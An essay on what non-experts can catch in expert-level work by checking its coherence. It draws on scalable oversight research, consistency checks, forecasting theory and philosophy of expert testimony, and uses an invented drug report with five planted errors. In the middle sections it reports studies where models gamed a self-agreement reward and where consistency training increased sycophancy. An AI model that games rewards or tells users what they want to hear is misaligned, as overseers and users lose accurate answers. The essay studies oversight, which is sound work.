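# What Non-Experts Can and Cannot Detect in Expert-Level Work by Checking Its Coherence

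## What lay judges, coherence checks and expert-level errors are

A lay judge is someone who must assess a piece of work without field knowledge, meaning the facts and methods that specialists in a subject know and outsiders do not. Jurors are lay judges when a toxicologist testifies about a poisoning, and so are patients who read medical advice from an AI system. An expert in one field can be a lay judge in another, as a heart surgeon is when she reads a surveyor's report on her house.

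Lay judges can still notice when the work is inconsistent. A witness may contradict his earlier testimony, or the slices of a pie chart may add up to 130%. A coherence check tests whether statements fit together by rules of logic, arithmetic or probability that hold in every field, so the person who runs it needs to know those rules but not the field. Many mistakes break no such rule. An expert-level error is one that a reader can recognise only with field knowledge, unless something else reveals it. How useful coherence checking is to outsiders depends on how often something else reveals such errors.

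### A drug trial with five errors

Take an invented case. A company tests a new painkiller on 40 patients with back pain, of whom 20 take the drug and 20 take a dummy pill. A person or an AI system then writes a report that describes the trial and ends with advice for doctors. It contains five errors:

1. The text gives the number of patients who recovered as 22, and the table gives it as 24.
2. The average pain score in the drug group is 3.47, although each of the 20 patients chose a whole number from 0 to 10.
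3. The section on safety cites a paper that does not exist.
4. The recommended dose is 400 mg twice a day for everyone. That is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and the same dose appears in the summary, the text and the table.
5. The advice leaves out a standard precaution, a blood test of liver function before treatment starts.

A reader can spot the mismatch between 22 and 24 without knowing what doctors count as recovery. They only need to know that one trial cannot have had both totals.

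Checking the average requires arithmetic. Twenty whole-number scores add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 0.05, and 3.47 is not. Nothing printed in the report openly contradicts the figure, so most readers would miss the problem. The calculation shows that the average and the number of patients can't both be right, but not which is wrong. If one patient had dropped out, 19 scores could produce that average (66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47), and the wrong number would be the 20.

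Somebody has to look up the invented citation to expose it. Searching for the title takes a minute and no expertise, but it is not a coherence check, because it compares the citation with the papers that exist, and the citation may agree with every other sentence in the report. Whether a check needs field knowledge is therefore separate from whether it tests coherence. The search also shows only whether the paper exists, and a reader may still need field knowledge to tell whether a real paper supports the claim beside it.

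Readers may skip a check even when it is easy. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to read an AI system's answers to questions about papers they had written. One of the ten noticed invented citation details without prompting, by chance, after seeing a mistake in their own name. According to the paper, eight found such details once they had a checklist that mentioned them.

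The kidney dose is the clearest expert-level error of the five. A pharmacist would object at once, but anyone else would find the same figure in three places and might well be reassured. If the summary had given 200 mg instead, an outsider would have known from the mismatch that something was wrong with the dosing, without knowing anything about kidneys. The words "unless something else gives it away" cover such cases.

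Martin-Boyle and colleagues recorded a real borderline error. When an expert asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction" and based a technical explanation on the mistake. The researchers noted that such explanations are internally consistent and might look credible to non-experts. An attentive outsider could have caught the wrong expansion, because the initials of "boundary value problem" are BVP, but the explanation that followed contained no such clue. The model in the study, Mixtral-8x7B, was small and already old by 2026, so the results don't show how often current systems make this kind of error.

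A coherence check cannot reveal the missing liver test, because it compares only the sentences that are there. Noticing what is missing takes field knowledge, or a published checklist if the reader knows that one exists. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of AI medical advice built from 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. A panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in those cases for benefit and harm, and the researchers then scored 20 language models and four clinical AI tools against the ratings, in tests that ran into June 2026. Individual models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a coherence check on a single answer cannot detect.

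### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond gave research on human judgment two terms for the difference between these errors, "coherence" and "correspondence". Philosophers had long used them for two rival theories of what makes a belief true, but Hammond used them for two standards by which a researcher can score a judgment. *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) quotes his definitions. Correspondence concerns the match "between the judgment and the empirical fact that is the object of the judgment", and coherence is "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment".

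Hammond thought that the choice of standard had split his field. Researchers in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested coherence, and people looked irrational in their experiments. For instance, people rank "A and B" as more probable than A alone, which violates the rules of probability. Researchers who followed the psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgments with outcomes and found that people looked well adapted to their surroundings. These results do not conflict, because a person can do badly on one standard and well on the other. For example, a desert forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent but wrong nearly every day.

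In the drug report, the two recovery totals and the impossible average fail on coherence. The citation and the kidney dose fail only on correspondence. The missing precaution doesn't fit neatly under either standard, because both apply to statements and an omission is the lack of one. The closest thing to a false statement is the implication that the advice is complete.

Lay judges test coherence largely because they have no better test. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes Hammond's 1996 remark about coherence research that "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact." Testing a statement's accuracy requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer to score it against. A pharmacist has the ground truth for the kidney dose, but the patient does not. Nobody yet has it for a forecast about next year, so experts are in much the same position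 as everyone else.

Later writers broadened both terms. Polonioli complains that "coherence" came to mean agreement with a formal model such as Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), while "correspondence" came to include speed, economy of effort and even reproductive success. Polonioli thinks rationality researchers should drop both terms. The objection is strong when the question is whether a person's way of thinking serves their goals, but much weaker when someone wants to know whether a document's statements are right. Hammond's narrow meanings are good enough for that purpose.

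### Three places to look for incoherence

A judge needs only the document to check whether a single text is consistent with itself. The recovery totals and the average can be checked this way. This mostly takes patience, since two contradictory statements may be forty pages apart.

A judge who can ask related questions can check more. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that forecast is good, the system must then put Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage at 50% or more, because a team has to get through the group stage to win the cup. A reader of the drug report could ask an AI system how likely a patient is to recover within a week and then, in a fresh conversation, within a month. If the answers are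 consistent, the second figure will not be lower than the first. Barristers do something similar in cross-examination, though a human witness remembers the earlier answer and can adjust the later one to match.

The rule that links the questions has to be one the judge can know without expertise in the field. "The dose should not rise as kidney function falls" also relates one answer to another, and it would be a sensible test for many drugs, but a lay judge who applies it is borrowing knowledge from pharmacology. Sometimes a little field knowledge is enough for a useful test. Fluri and colleagues tested chess programs far stronger than any human with rules that an amateur can verify, such as that swapping the two sides' positions should leave the evaluation unchanged.

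A reader can also ask the same question several times. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the answers can differ. If a system recommends 400 mg in six answers out of ten and 200 mg in the other four, the reader has reason to be wary. Repetition can even reveal an omission, because a reader who sees a liver test mentioned in three answers out of ten learns that such a precaution exists. But if all ten answers wrongly give 400 mg, asking again will not help, because this is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that a system gives with the same meaning every time.

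Rewording a question falls somewhere between repeating it and asking a related one. Wu and colleagues had physicians alter details of the medical cases without changing the right treatment, and every model did worse on the altered versions. The advice changed when it should have stayed the same, and an outsider might detect that. But physicians had to confirm that the altered details were irrelevant. A patient who rewords a question and gets a different answer cannot be sure whether the system is inconsistent or is responding to a difference that matters.

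### Why the question arises for AI systems

Developers rely on human judges to train AI systems. People compare or score a system's answers, and the developer adjusts the system towards the kind of answer they preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Users also act as judges when they read the output before acting on it. If raters cannot see an error, the answer containing it can score as well as a correct one, and training then does nothing to remove the error. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes rating mistakes caused by lack of time, attention or care as a tractable problem, but poor ratings on tasks that are too hard to evaluate as a fundamental one, because they persist "even given perfect information and extended time".

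Scalable oversight is the general name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. The term's emphasis has shifted from people's lack of time to their lack of skill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a user who could judge how well a machine had cleaned an office by inspecting it for hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead considers systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Extra time does little for someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, such as a patient who has never heard of liver function. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes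 a fast-growing practice of delegating oversight to cheaper AI judges, but these will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee, so the difficulty remains.

By 2026 the gap in ability had appeared in ordinary professional work. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for the same specialist cases with or without AI help. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Despite their medical training, they did not reliably pick out the model's valuable recommendations and often omitted them from their plans. Haste may explain part of this, since physicians who used the model exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average.

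On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, largely the work of an unreleased model. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reported that a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The mathematician judged that at least some of the papers, as written, were beyond even experts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For the other results, readers had to follow the argument themselves.

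Readers can no longer tell much about whether a proof is correct from how well it is written. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and that AI "has broken that signal", because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. OpenAI's papers suggest that bad writing is no longer a reliable sign of bad mathematics either. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of them to prove correct or fixable, Infobae reported, although another mathematician dismissed some of the writing as AI slop.

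Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Their claim is plausible for software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher admits to barely looking at raw code any more. But the mathematics papers make "long before" hard to sustain, because volume and difficulty became problems in that field at the same time.

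Coherence checking was one of the first remedies researchers considered. Bowman and colleagues described a problem from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a group of people with no medical training want sound medical advice from a language model but are not allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature. The group might ask the question in many different ways and accept only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues warned that this method was not guaranteed to work in every case. It would not catch the kidney dose in the drug report.

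## What a contradiction proves and what consistency leaves open

### A rule for catching errors without the answers

Someone who does not know the right answers to some questions can still know how those answers must relate to one another. Fluri and colleagues turned this into a general rule. Suppose a person can verify that a relation P holds between some questions. Suppose also that whenever P holds between questions, a second relation Q must hold between their true answers, whatever those are. If a system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, because if they were all right, they would satisfy Q.

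If f(x) stands for the system's answer to question x, the system is consistent when

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for every set of questions.

In their World Cup example, P is that a team cannot win without getting through the group stage, and Q is that Argentina's chance of winning must be no higher than its chance of getting through. Suppose that a system, asked before the tournament, gave 50% for winning and 40% for getting through. Those answers violate Q, so at least one of them is wrong. Perhaps the right figures were 15% and 40%, and the system overrated Argentina's chance of winning. Perhaps they were 50% and 90%, and it underrated Argentina's chance of getting through. Or perhaps they were 15% and 90%, and both answers were wrong. Choosing between these possibilities takes some knowledge of football. Similarly, a patient who finds two different doses in a report has a good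 reason not to follow it but still doesn't know what dose to take.

A sound check flags something only when there is a real error. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, which made their checks sound but meant they found fewer errors. Even so, a check is sound only if the questions actually stand in relation P. Some of their tests compared forecasts for a question and its reworded version, and they admitted that a few pairs might describe different events despite manual checking. One example asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", while the reworded version has "before 2035". A forecaster who takes "by 2035" to include that year could give two different answers without making a mistake. Looser rules would catch more errors, but someone would then have to separate the real ones from the false alarms.

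A complete check catches every error. Some arithmetic claims can be checked completely. If a system claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can verify this by multiplying the two numbers, including people who could never have found the factors. Claims about the world are different, because the rules of logic and arithmetic would hold equally well in a world where 400 mg of the painkiller was safe for people with kidney disease. A report could consistently describe that world without breaking any of those rules, so no coherence check can catch every error about which dose is safe.

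Even consistency is hard to establish. One counterexample proves that a system is inconsistent, but a judge can ask only some of the possible questions, and the next one might expose a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

### What incoherence costs a forecaster

When answers are probabilities, a judge can do a little more than point out a contradiction. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.7 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it will not. These should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4. A common way to score such forecasts is to count what happened as 1 and what did not as 0, then add up the squared differences between the forecasts and the outcomes. Lower scores are better.

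| Forecast (event, no event) | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.805 |

The repaired forecast beats the original by 0.02 whatever happens, and the reason is geometric. If the two probabilities are the coordinates of a point, the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the two possible outcomes. The original forecast, (0.7, 0.5), lies off this line, and the repaired one, (0.6, 0.4), is the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to the nearest point reduces the squared distance to every point on the line by the same amount, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

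The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that this works for incoherent forecasts in general under squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result to every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by announcing the probability they believe. They proved two things:

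- For any incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a lower penalty in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent forecast, no different forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

They assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the individual probabilities. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the first conclusion under much weaker conditions.

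The scoring rule must be proper. If the score were the plain distance from the outcome instead of its square, the repair would not improve the score, because both the original forecast and the repaired one would score 0.8 if the event happened and 1.2 if it did not.

So a lay judge can improve an incoherent forecast without knowing anything about its subject. But the guaranteed improvement is small, and it is only relative to the forecast the judge started with. The theorem does not show that coherent forecasts are generally more accurate than incoherent ones. A forecast that gives an event a 0.95 chance of happening and a 0.05 chance of not happening is coherent, but if the event does not happen, it scores much worse than the incoherent forecast of 0.7 and 0.5.

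The repaired forecast may not be sensible. In the World Cup example, the nearest coherent forecast to 50% and 40% is 45% for both questions. That scores better than the original in every outcome, but it implies that Argentina was certain to win every remaining match if it got through the group stage.

### What a pass is worth

If a check never raises false alarms, any contradiction it finds proves that the work contains an error. When it finds none, how much a judge learns depends on how many errors the check could have caught.

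Suppose a judge receives 1,000 reports, 300 of which contain exactly one error. Half of those errors make the report incoherent, and half, like the kidney dose, do not. The judge's coherence check raises no false alarms and catches 60% of the errors that cause incoherence, so it flags 90 reports. The other 910 pass, and 210 of them contain an error. A report that passes has a 23% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% before the check. No coherence check could catch 150 of the 210 remaining errors (71%).

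For other numbers, let e be the share of reports with an error, v the share of errors that are visible as incoherence, and c the share of visible errors that the check catches. The chance of an error after a pass is

e(1 − vc) / (1 − evc).

More careful checking raises c, but even if readers caught every visible error, 150 of the 850 remaining reports, or about 18%, would still be wrong. Lowering that share further requires testing the reports against the facts.

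The share of visible errors can also change. If a developer trains the system until its reports contain no incoherence, v falls to zero and the formula reduces to e. Every report then passes, so the judge learns nothing from a pass. The judge cannot tell whether the training corrected the visible errors, which would leave 150 bad reports in 1,000, or only made the system repeat its mistakes consistently, which would leave all 300.

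Experiments on AI systems have produced versions of the bad outcome. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, practised science questions and was rewarded whenever its final answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions and earning the full reward. On one question, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its answer. Training had rewarded only agreement among final answers, so asking the model the same question ten times would not have exposed the problem. A reader could still have seen it by comparing the reasoning with the answer.

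In a less extreme case, *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a larger model as it trained on problems from a mathematics competition, with its own majority answer treated as correct. Its answers came to agree with each other much faster than when it trained with the true answers, but its accuracy did not rise to match.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained 108 open models to misbehave, then applied seven methods of training a model to agree with itself. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Sycophancy in this experiment meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about common divisors, and it fell in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

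Africa and Mani argue that pressure towards consistency tends to remove faults that vary with wording or sampling, and can strengthen faults that stay the same. This fits the arithmetic above, since a judge who repeats or rewords questions also catches mainly the unstable faults. But the explanation is incomplete, because much of the reduction in reward hacking also appeared when the models trained on their own outputs with no selection for agreement. The researchers had also planted the models' faults, and faults that arise in ordinary training may respond differently.

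### Whether agreement makes a story more likely to be true

Some stories do more than avoid contradiction. Their parts support one another, and several people may tell them in the same way. Jurors and scientists treat this kind of coherence as evidence of truth. Philosophers have worked out when this is justified, usually using witnesses as the example.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone speaks, and each witness has an 80% chance of making the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The probability that the claim is true rises to 31% after one witness makes it, 64% after two, and 88% after three. These figures hold only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't help us predict another's. If the second and third witnesses merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 31%.

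For agreement to support a claim, each witness must also have some credibility individually. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish a claim even if no single report had any credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out a proof by Erik Olsson that this is impossible on the standard definitions of independence and credibility. If each witness is as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true, two independent reports do not change its probability. BonJour's defenders have proposed other definitions, but Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues there that these depart from the usual way of applying probability theory.

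Independence is the most important condition for a lay judge of AI output. In the drug report, 400 mg appears in the summary, the text and the table, but the same writer produced all three. Ten answers from one language model are not independent in the required sense either, because they come from the same training.

A writer can also make a story more coherent by adding to it. Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a detective who hears from several credible witnesses that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, and from another credible witness who saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The story now fits together, although it contains more claims that could be false. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed that a longer story can still be more probable than a shorter one, provided that reasonably reliable, independent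 reports support the additions. An AI system that invents a detail like the twin to resolve a contradiction has no such reports, so it makes its story more coherent without giving the judge any more evidence.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that if a ranking of stories by coherence depends only on how probable the various combinations of claims are, it cannot guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and each is somewhat reliable.

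Their proof compares two sets of three claims, with a different witness for each claim. For each set, they specify the probability, before anyone testifies, that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false. All the witnesses are equally reliable, with reliability r defined as 1 minus x, where x is the chance that a witness makes a claim when it is false divided by the chance that they make it when it is true. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the four prior probabilities, the chance that all three claims are true after all three witnesses have testified is

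a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, after testimony with r = 0.9 | All true, after testimony with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 61% | 17% |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 65% | 15% |

Set B is more likely to be true than set A when the witnesses' reliability is above 0.8, and less likely when it is below. Highly reliable witnesses rarely make two mistakes together, so the main danger is a single false claim, and set A is more exposed to that. Less reliable witnesses make two mistakes together more often, which counts against set B.

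The coherence of what witnesses say does not depend on their reliability, so whichever set a ranking puts first, there is a level of reliability at which the other set is more likely to be true. Both sets started with the same 5% chance of being entirely true, so a difference in initial plausibility cannot explain the result. Olsson had published a different impossibility proof in 2005. It needs only two witnesses who say the same thing, and it lets the judge's confidence in them change as the reports come in.

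These theorems show that a more coherent set of claims is not guaranteed to be more likely to be true, but it may still usually be so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations by Staffan Angere found that, on almost all the coherence measures that philosophers take seriously, the more coherent set is more likely to be true in most cases. Other critics dispute the conditions behind the proofs, such as what should be held fixed when comparing sets. Bovens and Hartmann themselves thought the weakest assumption was that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. Jurors who hear separate witnesses can reasonably give some weight to a coherent story. The case for doing the same with a single AI system's report is much weaker, because its claims don't come from independent sources, as even the favourable results assume.

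### Whether capable systems will stop looking incoherent

The calculation above assumed that a developer trains a system to be coherent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that visible incoherence will tend to disappear even if nobody tries to remove it. He makes this argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital.

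Incoherent preferences can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose a traveller in Berkeley prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to the preferred city each time. After three rides, the traveller is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. If they care about money at all, staying put would have been better by their own standards. Training that is strong and general enough should remove this kind of waste whenever a better alternative takes little computation to find. Any incoherence that humans can predict must take fairly little computation to identify, since humans managed it. So a sufficiently optimised system should have no large incoherence that humans can specify in advance.

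If this is right, a lay judge's checks will detect less as systems improve, and some errors may remain that the checks can't detect. Training can remove an incoherence because it wastes money or loses reward, but this doesn't apply to a factual error that has no such consequences for the system.

The first premise is strong when incoherence actually causes the system a loss, but often it will not. The traveller loses $150 only by taking all three taxis. A medical chatbot might tell one patient that the chance of recovery within a week is 40%, and tell another with the same condition that the chance within a month is 30%. If the developer scores each conversation separately, the training never penalises the contradiction itself. Arbital accepts that some incoherence may be harmless to the system, and that some kinds of training may overlook a particular form of it. This helps judges slightly,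 because they can look for contradictions between conversations that the training treated as unrelated.

The argument also has to allow for limited computing power. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it gives a low probability. They then ask how likely it is that the statement and an intermediate result useful in proving it are both true. The intermediate result may help the system find a proof and so give the pair a higher probability, even though the pair cannot be more likely than the statement alone. No real system can work out every consequence of its information, so some contradictions will always remain. The conclusion therefore covers only incoherence that humans could predict.

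A judge who can put a million questions to a system and compare the answers automatically can find a contradiction without predicting where it will occur. The judge needs only a rule that the answers should follow. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies in chess programs this way, although serious violations were rare. The argument therefore applies more to a patient who asks two or three follow-up questions than to an organisation that can run large numbers of tests.

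*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether more capable systems are more coherent. It divides models' errors into bias, where a model always picks the same wrong option, and variance, where it picks different options on different attempts. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As model size increased within one family, it fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

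This differs somewhat from the coherence Yudkowsky had in mind, since a model can vary from one attempt to the next without wasting anything. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were also well behind the best systems by late 2026. Still, the results are evidence against the simple assumption that greater capability makes the remaining errors more consistent. They also suggest that asking a hard question several times may stay useful for longer than Yudkowsky's argument implies. Variance made up a larger share of the larger models' error, but total error fell as the models grew, so the larger models did not necessarily contradict themselves more often overall.

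A developer can also remove the variation before a judge sees it. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts into one answer reduced error-incoherence. Combining attempts averages out random mistakes but leaves the ones the model makes every time, so a judge who receives only the combined answer cannot see the disagreement that might have been a warning.

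## The philosophical dispute over whether a novice can judge an expert's argument

Coherence checks miss many errors, so a lay judge who acts on an expert's report usually has to trust the expert as well. The philosopher John Hardwig called this trust blind in 1991, but he had given most of his reasons in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). There he admitted that he believed relativity theory although he lacked the mathematics to read the books that support it. He thought a layperson who asked the right questions might expose a few quacks, but only the obvious ones. A patient may suspect that a doctor is incompetent, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it.

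Hardwig allowed that a layperson might raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training could tell that it was. If the experts dismiss it, a rational layperson may have to accept that it was a bad objection even though it still seems good. The same can happen when the objection is that a report contradicts itself. Suppose a patient points out that the painkiller report gives both 22 and 24 recoveries, and the company replies that the two figures use different medical definitions of recovery. The patient was right to ask, but cannot tell whether the definitions really account for the difference.

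Hardwig argued that trusting experts can be rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, for instance that the expert has studied the question for years, and deferring is then more rational than making up their own mind. He also thought laypeople could refuse to defer to an expert they suspected of bias, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. But he conceded that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend judgment or settle on a belief for nonrational reasons.

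### Goldman's two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) described the novice/2-experts problem, in which two people who claim to be experts contradict each other and a novice with no usable opinions about the subject must decide which of them to trust more. Goldman compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether novices can make similar checks on intellectual experts.

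Goldman divided the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. In the drug report, "400 mg is safe for people with kidney disease" is esoteric for most readers, and "the table gives 24 recoveries" is exoteric. Some esoteric statements use technical language the novice does not understand, while others, like the one about the dose, are clear but still impossible for the novice to check. A statement can also change from esoteric to exoteric. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it now, but anyone in the city will be able to on that day.

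Goldman used the term "direct argumentative justification" for the ordinary way an argument convinces someone. The listener has good reason to accept the premises, sees that they strongly support the conclusion, and accepts the conclusion for that reason. Goldman thought novices would find this hard because many of the premises are esoteric.

Novices also struggle to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose an expert says that rats tolerated ten times the human dose of the painkiller, so the drug is safe for people. A novice may accept the fact about the rats but not know how well rats predict human reactions to drugs of this kind. The expert will say that they predict them well, the rival will deny it, and the novice will still be unable to tell who is right. Novices are also unaware of many facts that could undermine the argument, such as an earlier drug that was harmless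 to rats but poisoned people.

A novice can still use a coherence check to test an inference that rests on arithmetic or logic. If an expert reports that 12 of 20 patients recovered and concludes that most patients did not recover, anyone can see the mistake. But technical language can hide even a direct contradiction. Someone who doesn't know that "nephrotoxic" means harmful to the kidneys won't see the conflict when a report calls a drug nephrotoxic on one page and harmless to the kidneys on another. And in an inference like the one about the rats, the evidence only makes the conclusion more likely. An expert can overestimate how much more likely without contradicting anything.

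Goldman put more hope in "indirect argumentative justification", in which the novice judges the experts by how they debate instead of judging their conclusions directly. Suppose that whenever expert B offers evidence, expert A presents an apparent rebuttal, but when A offers evidence, B never rebuts it. The novice cannot tell whether A's rebuttals are correct. Goldman nevertheless called A "dialectically superior". He thought the novice could conclude that A is more likely to be right, because the best explanation of A's performance is that A knows more about the question. He called this an indicator, not a proof. By dialectical superiority he meant more than debating skill, and he considered speed and smoothness much weaker signs because a well-coached witness can have both.

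A novice who reasons in this way gains a reason to think that A has better reasons than B, but doesn't acquire A's own reasons. Goldman complained that Hardwig gave this possibility too little attention. The complaint is only partly fair, because Hardwig said that laypeople can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. He denied only that this would help them when the best experts disagreed.

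Goldman listed four other kinds of evidence, none of which requires the novice to follow an argument:

- Agreement from other experts counts if, like good witnesses, they are at least partly independent of one another.
- People who can judge expertise may vouch for an expert, either directly or through degrees and other credentials.
- Interests and biases can count against an expert, and Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
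- A track record of claims that outsiders could later check, such as eclipse predictions or successful repairs, may be the best evidence of all, although a juror has no chance to collect it during a trial.

### Experts who only sound right

The legal scholar Scott Brewer criticised judgments based on demeanour in a 1998 article on scientific testimony in court. As Goldman reports, Brewer considered demeanour an especially bad guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in adversarial legal systems, where each side can look for a witness who will seem authoritative to a jury. Goldman accepted the point and called the use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter". A client who can pay for a confident manner can also pay for a prepared answer to every point, so the problem would remain even if Goldman added that a novice should ignore the delivery and count the points an expert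 answers. Brewer also examined other ways non-experts might judge experts, including general rules of evidence and reasoning, which would cover coherence checks.

Thomas Grundmann, in a handbook chapter also called *Experts*, presents the worry as a dilemma. Laypeople can observe how many objections someone raises, how many they answer and how quickly, but a quack may match or outdo a genuine expert on these measures. Good objections and correct answers would be more reliable signs, but it is doubtful that laypeople can recognise them.

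Grundmann's example is a German television debate about nitrogen oxides in January 2019, when politicians were discussing bans on diesel cars in cities. Dieter Köhler, a lung doctor, had published a paper with more than 100 co-signatories disputing that small breaches of the legal limit were harmful. He argued that if they were, regular smokers would die within months, because they inhale far higher concentrations. His opponent was Heinz-Erich Wichmann, an epidemiologist who researched the subject and shared the view of the overwhelming majority of specialists. According to Grundmann, Köhler was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while Wichmann argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. The audience was baffled, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing.

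This shows that a good performance can mislead people, but it is not a clear counterexample to Goldman. He had compared an expert who answers every point with one who answers none, and he had warned against relying on how quickly an expert answers.

Malte Kreutzfeldt, a journalist at the newspaper *taz*, showed that Köhler's paper was full of calculation errors. According to Medium Magazin (2020), hardly anyone in the media had questioned it before then. DW's *German lung doctors admit to mistakes in study* (2019) reported that Köhler acknowledged the errors. A layperson can redo a calculation without being able to assess hundreds of air pollution studies, although they may have to look up some of the numbers. But bad arithmetic in an argument against the limit does not show that the limit is right, and laypeople still had to rely on specialists to judge that. One clue to specialists' views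 was that only 112 of the 3,800 lung doctors whom Köhler's side had asked to sign did so, though some of the others may simply not have replied.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, extends the objection to all five of Goldman's sources of evidence. Experts who pass judgment on questions in someone else's field, which philosophers call "epistemic trespassing", are usually unreliable. Levy argues that novices who choose between experts in a lasting dispute do much the same thing with even less training.

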